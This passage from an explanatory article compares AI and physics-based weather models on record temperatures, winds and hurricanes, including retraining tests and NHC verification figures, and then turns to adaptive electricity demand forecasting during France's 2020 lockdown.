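Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. Let Y be the outcome, μ the true average of the possible outcomes given everything the forecaster knows, and u a threshold. If the forecast is μ, its average error on the days that pass the threshold is

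μ − E(Y given Y > u) < 0

Raising u discards the mildest of the selected days, so the average of the rest rises or stays the same. Since μ doesn't change, the underestimate also grows or stays the same. The proof applies to days with the same information, whereas a real chart mixes many places and situations, so the growth need not be as regular as in the example. But a growing underestimate alone doesn't show that a model can't go beyond its training data.

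Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran two checks. First, they scored how well the models forecast whether a record would occur. Recall is the share of actual records that a model forecast, and precision is the share of its forecast records that came true, so false alarms lower precision. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down by the same number of standard deviations everywhere, which corrects for a model that always runs too low. HRES still had higher precision at the same recall. Second, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's analyses forecast a record. HRES again had the lower error, though on far fewer cases.

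### Two versions of the truth

These checks don't address another problem in the main comparison, which is that Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 but HRES's errors against ECMWF's own analysis. This is standard practice, meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the datasets, but the datasets differ greatly on records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, and only 317,268 appeared in both.

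Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and measured every model against both datasets. The table gives the RMSE two days ahead for records identified in ERA5, in °C for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Records | Measured against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| Heat | ECMWF analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
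| Cold | ECMWF analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Wind | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, which model does better depends entirely on the dataset used as the truth. The main comparison measures each model against its own dataset, which gives 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast. This also gives HRES an easier target. Some readings count as records only because ERA5 happens to be high there, and the analysis used to score HRES tends to be milder on those days.

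Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they started GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's analyses and scored all the models against the same analysis, and HRES still performed best. But ECMWF uses its physics-based model to help produce that analysis, which probably favours HRES, just as ERA5 favours models trained on it. The wind result is more reliable, because HRES had the lower error on observed wind records whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

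### Misses and false alarms

Zhang also co-wrote a follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which narrows the original conclusion. It tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022, using ECMWF's analysis as the reference for all four. The table shows the share of actual records that each model missed and the share of its forecast records that were false alarms, over lead times from one to ten days.

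| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

For heat, HRES missed fewer records than GraphCast but raised more false alarms. It forecast about 1.5 heat records for every one that occurred, while GraphCast forecast 0.6. For wind, HRES missed fewer records than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and also raised fewer false alarms.

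The ranking depended on the score. On observed records alone, HRES was generally best, as in the original study. Biegert and colleagues also used a version of squared error that covers every day but counts only the part of an error above the record. With that score, HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times. This score penalises false alarms more than misses. If a model forecasts 2 °C above the record and the day turns out 2 °C below it, the penalty is 12, compared with 4 for the opposite error. The score may also favour models trained on squared error. Neither score is neutral, and a health service that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave has good reason to prefer HRES's pattern of errors.

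Forecasts can also be compared by how much information they contain, whatever their raw values. If a model forecasts 37 °C whenever there is a one-in-five chance of passing 40 °C, a user who knows its history can still issue a useful warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's 2020 forecasts into probabilities on this principle. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at thresholds as high as the old records. The conversion was fitted to the same year it was scored on, so a real service would do somewhat worse than these results suggest. With the same kind of conversion for 2022, no model was consistently best.

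### Why the AI models fell short

Zhang and colleagues discuss three possible causes. The networks had few or no examples of such extreme values, they were trained with a loss that rewards forecasting the average, and nothing in them enforces physical laws such as the conservation of energy. The researchers can't separate these causes by comparing the models, because all three AI models share all three features and HRES has none. They favour the view that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations hold at any temperature.

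It is hard to tell from local records whether a model lacked examples of an event. GraphCast uses the same parameters everywhere on Earth, so, like the river models trained on many catchments, it may have learned from similar values elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions. Researchers have run a cleaner test for hurricanes by removing the extreme cases from the training data and training the model again.

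Training on squared error explains why the AI models forecast so few records, but it doesn't by itself explain why HRES was less biased on days when records fell. HRES calculates one possible future instead of an average. Suppose a third forecaster also gives a single possibility, by picking one of the ten outcomes at random each day. It predicts a record on a fifth of days, which is how often records occur. But its picks are unrelated to what will happen, so its forecasts on record days still average 37.2 °C, and it has the same bias as the forecaster who always gives the average.

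So HRES must have had another advantage. Biegert and colleagues found that the models in their test contained roughly the same amount of information about the coming records, which makes a difference in information a less likely explanation. For heat, likelier reasons are HRES's tendency to forecast too many records and the choice of reference data. For wind, something about the physics or the finer grid may have helped, since the advantage remained when the reference data changed.

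Training on data from a colder climate may add to the models' underestimate of heat, as with the cold bias Landsberg and Barnes found, but it can't explain why the same models forecast temperatures that were too high during record cold.

### Ensembles that forecast a range

The models in the April study date from 2023. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved, called them an "older generation" in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts called members. Developers train many of these models with scores that reward a realistic range of outcomes. In the ten-day example, an ideal ensemble would have a fifth of its members above 40 °C on each day.

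The Brier score can fairly assess probability forecasts of rare events. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event occurs on two of the ten days, forecasting 20% every day scores 0.16, always forecasting 0% scores 0.20, and always forecasting 100% scores 0.80. Exaggerating the risk therefore worsens the score.

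These models also help separate the possible causes. They have the same shortage of extreme examples and mostly the same lack of physical constraints, but they aren't trained to predict the average. Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with records.

Wessel and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with the 50-member ensemble from ECMWF's physics-based model on the heat records of 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, scored against ECMWF's analysis, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. Twelve hours before the peak of the July 2022 heatwave, every member of the physics-based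 ensemble was too cool for London, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

A simple correction closes much of that gap. When Wessel and colleagues adjusted the average and spread of the physics-based ensemble using its errors from 2018 and 2019, only 9% to 16% of records exceeded all its members. Its Brier score for records improved by 14%, which narrowed the AI ensembles' lead but did not eliminate it.

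The results again depended on the reference data. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles had a better Brier score for records than the physics-based ensemble at three and a half days but a worse one at three days. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. About half of the station records still exceeded every forecast in an AI ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

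Some of these events may not have been unprecedented for WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues defined records against 1979 to 2017, but the model trained on data through 2021, which may have included higher values. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records against 1979 to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles on forecasts for 2022, using a score that covers both the chance of passing the record and the size of the excess. When scored against ERA5, all four did better than the physics-based ensemble on temperature. Two days ahead, the improvement was 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. By day ten, it was 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

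A model can get a better score of this kind without forecasting the records themselves any better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from days without a record, when it gave a record a lower probability. On days with a record, its error over the whole range of temperatures was 3% higher than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented heat. The other three ensembles improved on both kinds of day.

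There is little evidence on temperatures far above the old records. Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold to two standard deviations above the record, based on how much each month's highest temperature varied from year to year. The AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62% two days ahead. But only 28 readings in the year passed that threshold, and the physics-based ensemble was easy to beat because it forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. On those 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% higher than the physics-based ensemble's.

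Together, these tests suggest that scarce examples and missing physics don't by themselves make an AI model worse than a physics-based one at forecasting record temperatures. AI models could still be weaker on the most extreme days. The tests also don't isolate the effect of the new training method, because the newer models differ in design and training data too.

There is less evidence on AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) ranks it best of several AI models in regions with extreme heat, ahead of FuXi and ArchesWeather, which had the best global scores. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares the AIFS ensemble with the physics-based one at weather stations, but not specifically on record-breaking weather. The raw AIFS forecasts were about 5% worse a day ahead, and after statistical correction the difference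 was not significant at more than 70% of stations.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side. Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, told Tandon that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Results from the newer ensembles weaken that warning for heat, but it applies more strongly to wind. Three of the four AI ensembles tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting wind records two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For winds far above the old record, forecast ten days ahead, only one of the four still did better than the physics-based ensemble. Neither ensemble study covers record rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues also left out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

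## Hurricane forecasts for storms stronger than the training examples

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether AI weather models underestimated records because they lacked extreme training examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this cause on its own for hurricanes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by training the same model with and without examples of strong storms.

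Hurricanes and typhoons are tropical cyclones that occur in different oceans. Forecasters sort hurricanes into five categories by their strongest sustained wind, with Category 1 starting at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157. Another measure of strength is the air pressure at the centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

### Training without strong storms

The researchers trained FourCastNet, which forecasts 20 variables in six-hour steps, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. To exclude strong storms, they deleted every moment when the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which corresponds roughly to Category 3 in ERA5. This removed a quarter of the training data.

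They trained five versions on different data, each from five random starting points, for 25 networks in all. The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Version | Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Control | A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same as the full version |
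| No strong storms | Strong storms throughout the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No western Pacific | Strong storms in the western Pacific | Every western Pacific storm strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| No North Atlantic | Strong storms in the North Atlantic | The same for North Atlantic storms |

The control version lost just as much data as the version without strong storms, but it still matched the full version. Having less data therefore does not explain why the version without strong storms did worse.

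In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each version, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting states. In nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

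Across all 20 storms, this version forecast some strengthening on the first day, but the strengthening slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa. When the forecast started after a storm had passed that level, the network predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the pressures in the training data.

The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The version trained without strong storms was about as good as the full version at forecasting global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the tracks of Category 5 storms. A storm's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it along, and those winds are not rare.

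The deletions may exaggerate the failure slightly. Because training also uses the next two time steps, the researchers had to delete the 12 hours before each storm passed 988 hPa. If ten storms reach 990 hPa and six deepen to 985 hPa within 12 hours, the deletions remove those six examples and keep the four storms that stalled or weakened. The network then learns that storms at 990 hPa stop deepening. But a real record with no strong storms would lack the same examples.

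Missing physics is a less likely cause. Above the lowest kilometre or so of a tropical cyclone, the inward push of pressure roughly balances two outward forces:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, and f is a factor for the Earth's rotation. Category 5 storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full version broke it about as badly as those from the version trained without strong storms. Since the full version still forecast strong storms fairly well, breaking the balance can't explain why the other version failed.

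Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share this limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but the team tested only FourCastNet, an early model that took relatively little computing power to retrain. They also caution that other kinds of extreme weather may behave differently. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who tested forecasts of record heat, cold and wind, dispute the claim that AI models generally fail beyond past extremes.

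### Learning from storms elsewhere

Even the version trained without strong tropical cyclones had examples of pressures well below 988 hPa, because the researchers had not removed the large storms of the middle latitudes. These examples didn't help, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and very low pressure can occur with light winds.

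Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 Category 5 storms there. Similarly, a river model can forecast an ungauged river after training on other catchments. Sun and colleagues found the result surprising because the inputs contain indirect information about location, which a network could have used to learn separate rules for each ocean.

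The two versions were still less accurate than the full one, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That explanation is more convincing for the western Pacific, which held about 51% of the deleted data, than for the North Atlantic, which held 9%. Training examples from the same region may therefore be somewhat more useful than others. But the Atlantic evidence is thin, because at most seven of the 20 test storms could have been there.

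A rainfall generator called StormGen provides a possible counterexample. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes training it without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated storms in the excluded range. But its inputs included each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, so it didn't have to forecast that the storm would become extreme. The training data may also have included storms that were as long or as intense as the excluded ones, but not both.

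### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined how AI models forecast it. In the ERA5 data they used, rainfall averaged over a square 100 km wide reached 60 mm in the wettest 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area.

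Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm, but their totals for the whole storm were about 10% and 15% too low, respectively. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm. FuXi got the timing right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

Sun and colleagues call learning from weaker local events extrapolation, and learning from equally strong events elsewhere translocation. The Dubai storm was a mid-latitude storm, and the training data included many others between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain. The wind and humidity were each within Dubai's historical range, but their combination was new there and carried an unprecedented amount of moisture northwards.

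This makes translocation the more likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than for hurricanes. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computation, so the researchers continued training on altered data and measured which parts of the world influenced the forecast for Dubai. GraphCast's forecast depended mainly on nearby conditions, but also on conditions from the Atlantic to the Pacific. The results suggested translocation, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation.

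FuXi's forecast suggests that similar storms elsewhere in the training data aren't always enough. The event also doesn't show that AI models are better than physics-based ones, because ECMWF's physics-based model forecast it well too.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI weather models in its forecasts in 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. Every six hours, NHC forecasts each storm's position and strongest wind up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the forecasts with a reconstruction of what each storm did. The tables use the 2025 results from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*.

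The first table gives the average track error in nautical miles (1.85 km each) for forecasts one, three and five days ahead. HAFS-A is a US physics-based model designed for hurricanes, and GFS is the main US global model. The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms.

| Track error | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
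|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26 | 67 | 173 | 28 | 45 | 87 |
| NHC official | 31 | 81 | 169 | 27 | 53 | 112 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 38 | 103 | 175 | 35 | 71 | 136 |
| GFS | 46 | 129 | 362 | 30 | 78 | 159 |
| HAFS-A | 45 | 107 | 180 | 33 | 85 | 163 |
| Baseline | 89 | 294 | 429 | 72 | 231 | 404 |

The second table gives the average error in the strongest wind, in knots (1.15 miles per hour each).

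| Intensity error | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
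| Baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

The three-day track error of DeepMind's model in the Atlantic was 18% lower than the official forecast's and close to the ECMWF model's two-day error of 65 nautical miles. This is consistent with DeepMind's claim, in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026), that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

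DeepMind's model predicted intensity about as well as the official forecast in the Atlantic but less well in the eastern Pacific, where HAFS-A also did much better five days ahead. DeepMind's skill against the baseline three days ahead was 0.53 in the Atlantic and 0.33 in the eastern Pacific. The Atlantic storms were unusually hard to forecast, and the baseline's intensity errors there were up to 90% above their average for the previous five years.

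NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's output when they wrote the official forecast, so it is not an independent comparison. The physics-based models are also at a disadvantage because they usually finish too late for the current forecast, so NHC takes an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's latest position and strength.

### Rapid intensification

Rapid intensification is an increase in a storm's wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It is the closest everyday equivalent to the test on Hurricane Lee. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, which made up about 10% of the forecasts.

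Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts of rapid intensification over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025. In both oceans, NHC's official forecasts detected more cases than the models did. The official forecasts also had a higher critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts of rapid intensification divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. DeepMind's model was in use for only the last season, so this comparison provides little evidence of its skill.

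Brian Tang of the University at Albany led a more direct test, which Nakamura (2026) describes in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか*. It covered tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. DeepMind's model had a smaller average wind error than the US hurricane model one to five days ahead, but the winds it forecast were too weak on average, and this bias grew with lead time. It also underestimated rapid intensification, and the actual wind fell outside its forecast range more often than it should have. The test used an older version of the model, so the current one may differ.

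Researchers who look only at storms that intensified rapidly should expect some underestimation, for the same reason that even an ideal average forecast is too cool on record-hot days. But that selection can't explain a low bias over all storms. A low bias also isn't unique to AI. NHC's five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were 8.8 knots too low on average.

The model can still forecast rapid intensification in individual storms. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that, about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly. Melissa hit the island as a Category 5 storm. NHC and DeepMind both cautioned against judging the model by one storm. Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, says in the National Weather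 Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that traditional models did better in other cases.

### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model has also forecast track well in 2026, according to preliminary figures in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Up to 6 September, it had the lowest track error of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Five days ahead, its error was up to 30% lower than NHC's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and the best ones came from HCCA, a weighted combination of several models.

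The model's track forecasts were still more accurate than NHC's in mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) describes an analysis of forecasts for that storm by HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving NHC. In that analysis, DeepMind's model forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The European and US physics-based ensembles forecast landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

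Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, the lowest count since 1925, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). The season's evidence on strong storms therefore comes mostly from the Pacific. The eastern Pacific alone had ten hurricanes, three of them Category 5 (WPTV, *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane*, 2026). NHC published its full 2025 results in March 2026, so official figures for all of 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

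Even two full seasons provide fewer independent tests than forecasts, because a model that misjudges the winds steering one storm may repeat the error in forecast after forecast. NHC issues a forecast every six hours, and a five-day forecast can be checked only if the storm survives until the date being forecast, so a storm that lasts ten days produces about 20 that can be checked. The 59 five-day forecasts behind the Atlantic track figures for 2025 could come from as few as three such storms. DeepMind's model also wasn't yet available for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific that year.

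The model's lead in forecasting storm tracks is fairly convincing, since it appeared in both oceans in 2025 and again in 2026. The figures are much weaker evidence of how it handles Category 5 storms, because there were so few. Probably no storm was stronger than the strongest in its training data, so the figures don't show how the model would handle one that was.

### Why the model could forecast Category 5 storms

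DeepMind's model learned from thousands of past storms, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), and some of them were almost certainly stronger than any it has forecast in use. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica with winds of 185 miles per hour, among the strongest of any Atlantic storm at landfall, but Norcross (2025), in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*, puts the winds of Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in 2013, at an estimated 195. The central pressure of Hurricane Polo, the strongest eastern Pacific storm of 2026, fell to 892 hPa, but Hurricane Patricia's had fallen to 872 in 2015, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

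DeepMind's model is therefore comparable to the full version of FourCastNet, which also forecast strong storms fairly well. The success of DeepMind's model with Melissa doesn't contradict the failure of the FourCastNet version trained without any strong storms. If Melissa was stronger than any storm in the Atlantic record, the closest comparison is the version trained without strong Atlantic storms, which could still learn from strong Pacific ones.

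The training data also have to show how strong the storms were. ERA5 smooths out the small core of a tropical cyclone, so Sun and colleagues set their Category 5 threshold at 970 hPa, far above Polo's measured pressure. ECMWF's AI model forecast storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple baseline, according to Lowry. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction for the single forecast, but not yet for the ensemble. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size.

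DeepMind added historical records of how individual hurricanes developed to its model's training data. In KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave, a research scientist at Colorado State University who analyses AI forecasts, credits these records for the model's good intensity forecasts.

### Combining the forecasts

NHC's forecasters don't rely on a single model. They compare several, along with combinations called consensus forecasts. Suppose two unbiased models each have a typical (RMS) error of s, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

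s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two models each have a typical error of 10 knots, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 9.7 knots when the correlation between their errors is 0.9, but 7.7 knots when it is 0.2. A model that makes different errors is therefore useful even if it is no more accurate, and Hogsett says AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors.

An equally weighted average can be less accurate than the better model alone if the other model is much worse. If the two models' typical errors are 10 and 30 knots and the errors are unrelated, the average's typical error is √(10² + 30²) / 2, or about 16 knots. HCCA therefore weights its models by past performance and tries to correct their biases. In 2025, DeepMind's model alone still had a lower three-day track error in the Atlantic than HCCA, 67 nautical miles compared with 87. NHC added the DeepMind model to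 some of its consensus forecasts in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes between successive model runs. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than NHC's official forecast, but its early forecasts shifted far more. Lowry explains that NHC gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because decisions such as large evacuations are hard to reverse.

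Combining models gives less protection when a storm is stronger than any in the training data, particularly if most of them are AI models with the same gap. Forecasters can check whether a storm has already exceeded the training examples, but they can't use this check to identify a weak storm that will later do so. The FourCastNet version trained without strong storms failed on storms that were still weak, too. A physics-based hurricane model's forecast of much more strengthening than the AI models predict would then be a useful warning, even if the physics-based model has a higher average error.

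## Electricity forecasts when daily habits change

Electricity demand depends on people's habits, which changed within days in spring 2020. Demand became much lower than before at the same temperature, hour and weekday. This was a relation shift, whereas the floods, heat records and hurricanes in the previous sections were mostly input shifts.

### What each input contributes

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, used a generalised additive model (GAM). EDF, France's main electricity supplier and the employer of all three researchers, uses this kind of model as its lead forecasting tool. A GAM adds up separate contributions, most of them smooth curves fitted to one or two inputs:

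demand = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + noise

The researchers trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They fitted 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day, so the time of day determines which model makes the forecast. Each model has the same inputs:

- The day of the week sets a level, which differs between summer and winter clock time.
- Demand at the same time yesterday and a week ago shows the recent level. Yesterday's demand has a different coefficient for each weekday, because demand normally jumps from Sunday to Monday but hardly changes from Monday to Tuesday.
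- Temperature enters as the current value and as several running averages, since buildings cool slowly and a cold spell takes time to have its full effect.
- The time of year runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December.
- The date allows for a slow trend over the years.

The yearly cycle comes mainly from three of these inputs. Temperature accounts for heating and cooling. The time of year covers regular effects that temperature doesn't explain, such as short winter days and summer holidays. Recent demand also reflects the season, because yesterday's figure is already high in winter.

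The French model has no separate term for public holidays. A holiday can cause two errors in such a model, one on the day itself and another when the low demand becomes an input to later forecasts. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe a likely case in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. Their model had forecast too much demand on 5 February in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a local holiday, so they cut that day's midday forecast by about 3.8%. A week later they corrected the recorded demand for 5 February so that it wouldn't distort the next forecasts.

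### The French lockdown

France's lockdown officially began on 17 March 2020, but electricity demand had already fallen the day before, and the pattern of an ordinary weekday came to resemble a Saturday's. From September 2019 to 15 March 2020, the generalized additive model (GAM) had an average error of 1.39% of demand. In the first month of lockdown, it kept forecasting too much demand. Its average error rose to 4.83%, and its root-mean-square error rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts.

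The model used the previous day's demand as an input, but this didn't correct its forecasts enough because its coefficients still reflected the working week before lockdown. When Obst and colleagues retrained the model slightly on lockdown data, only the coefficients on past demand changed much. Monday's fell and Saturday's rose. Before retraining, the model had been adding the usual Monday increase to Sunday's low demand, although most businesses were still closed.

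The error of a model that used only past demand rose less, from 4.10% to 5.44%, but was still higher than the GAM's. Recording whether businesses were open wouldn't have solved the problem either, because France had no earlier lockdown from which a model could learn the effect, whereas the shop in the first section had closed before.

Italy's lockdown had started a week before France's, so the researchers applied the changes seen in Italian demand to the French model. Over the first two days, this reduced the RMSE from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. But the adjustment soon made the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From 16 April to 7 June, the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, about twice the original GAM's 3.12%.

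### How a Kalman filter updates the model

A Kalman filter adjusts a model's coefficients each time an outcome arrives. (The traffic adapter described earlier used only inputs.) Obst and colleagues kept the GAM's fitted curves and adjusted ten coefficients, a constant and nine multipliers. For a single coefficient θ, which multiplies a known value f, the steps are

forecast = θ × f

K = P × f / (f² × P + σ²)

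new θ = θ − K × (forecast − outcome)

new P = P − K × f × P + Q

Here P is the variance that describes the uncertainty about θ, σ² is the variance of ordinary noise in demand, and Q is the variance of the change expected in θ before the next observation. K determines how strongly the filter responds to an error.

Suppose the old model forecasts 50 GW for 8 am (f = 50) and θ starts at 1. P is 0.0004, so θ is typically wrong by 0.02, or 1 GW of demand. The noise is also about 1 GW, so σ² = 1. Actual demand is 45 GW.

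K = 0.0004 × 50 / (2,500 × 0.0004 + 1) = 0.01

new θ = 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.95

If the old model again gives 50 GW for the next day, the new forecast is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 GW. The filter has removed half the error because, in its model, noise and a wrong coefficient each account for half the expected variance.

The new P is 0.0002 + Q. With Q = 0, P shrinks with each update, so the filter responds less each time. If demand stays at 45 GW, the next two forecasts are 46.7 and 46.3 GW. With Q = 0.0002, P returns to 0.0004 every day, so each update removes half of the remaining error and the forecasts are 46.3 and 45.6 GW.

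After years of stable data and no allowance for change, P is tiny. If P were 0.000004, the filter would correct only about 1% of the first forecast error. Obst and colleagues therefore also tried a "break", a single large value of Q at the start of lockdown that makes the filter's estimates uncertain again. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Version | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
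|---|---|---|---|
| GAM without updates | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, Q estimated from earlier years | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of 12 models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter with a break had 43% less error than the GAM in the first month and 48% less in the second period, when the filter's error was close to the GAM's before lockdown. The periods fall in different seasons, so comparing versions is more reliable than comparing periods. The researchers used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in real use would be somewhat higher. They also set the date of the break by hand, which is easy when a government announces a lockdown but much harder when habits change gradually.

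One of the 12 models in the combination forecast every day as if it were a Saturday. Its error in the first month was 6.09%, yet including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too little demand while most of the others forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

### The cost of adapting quickly

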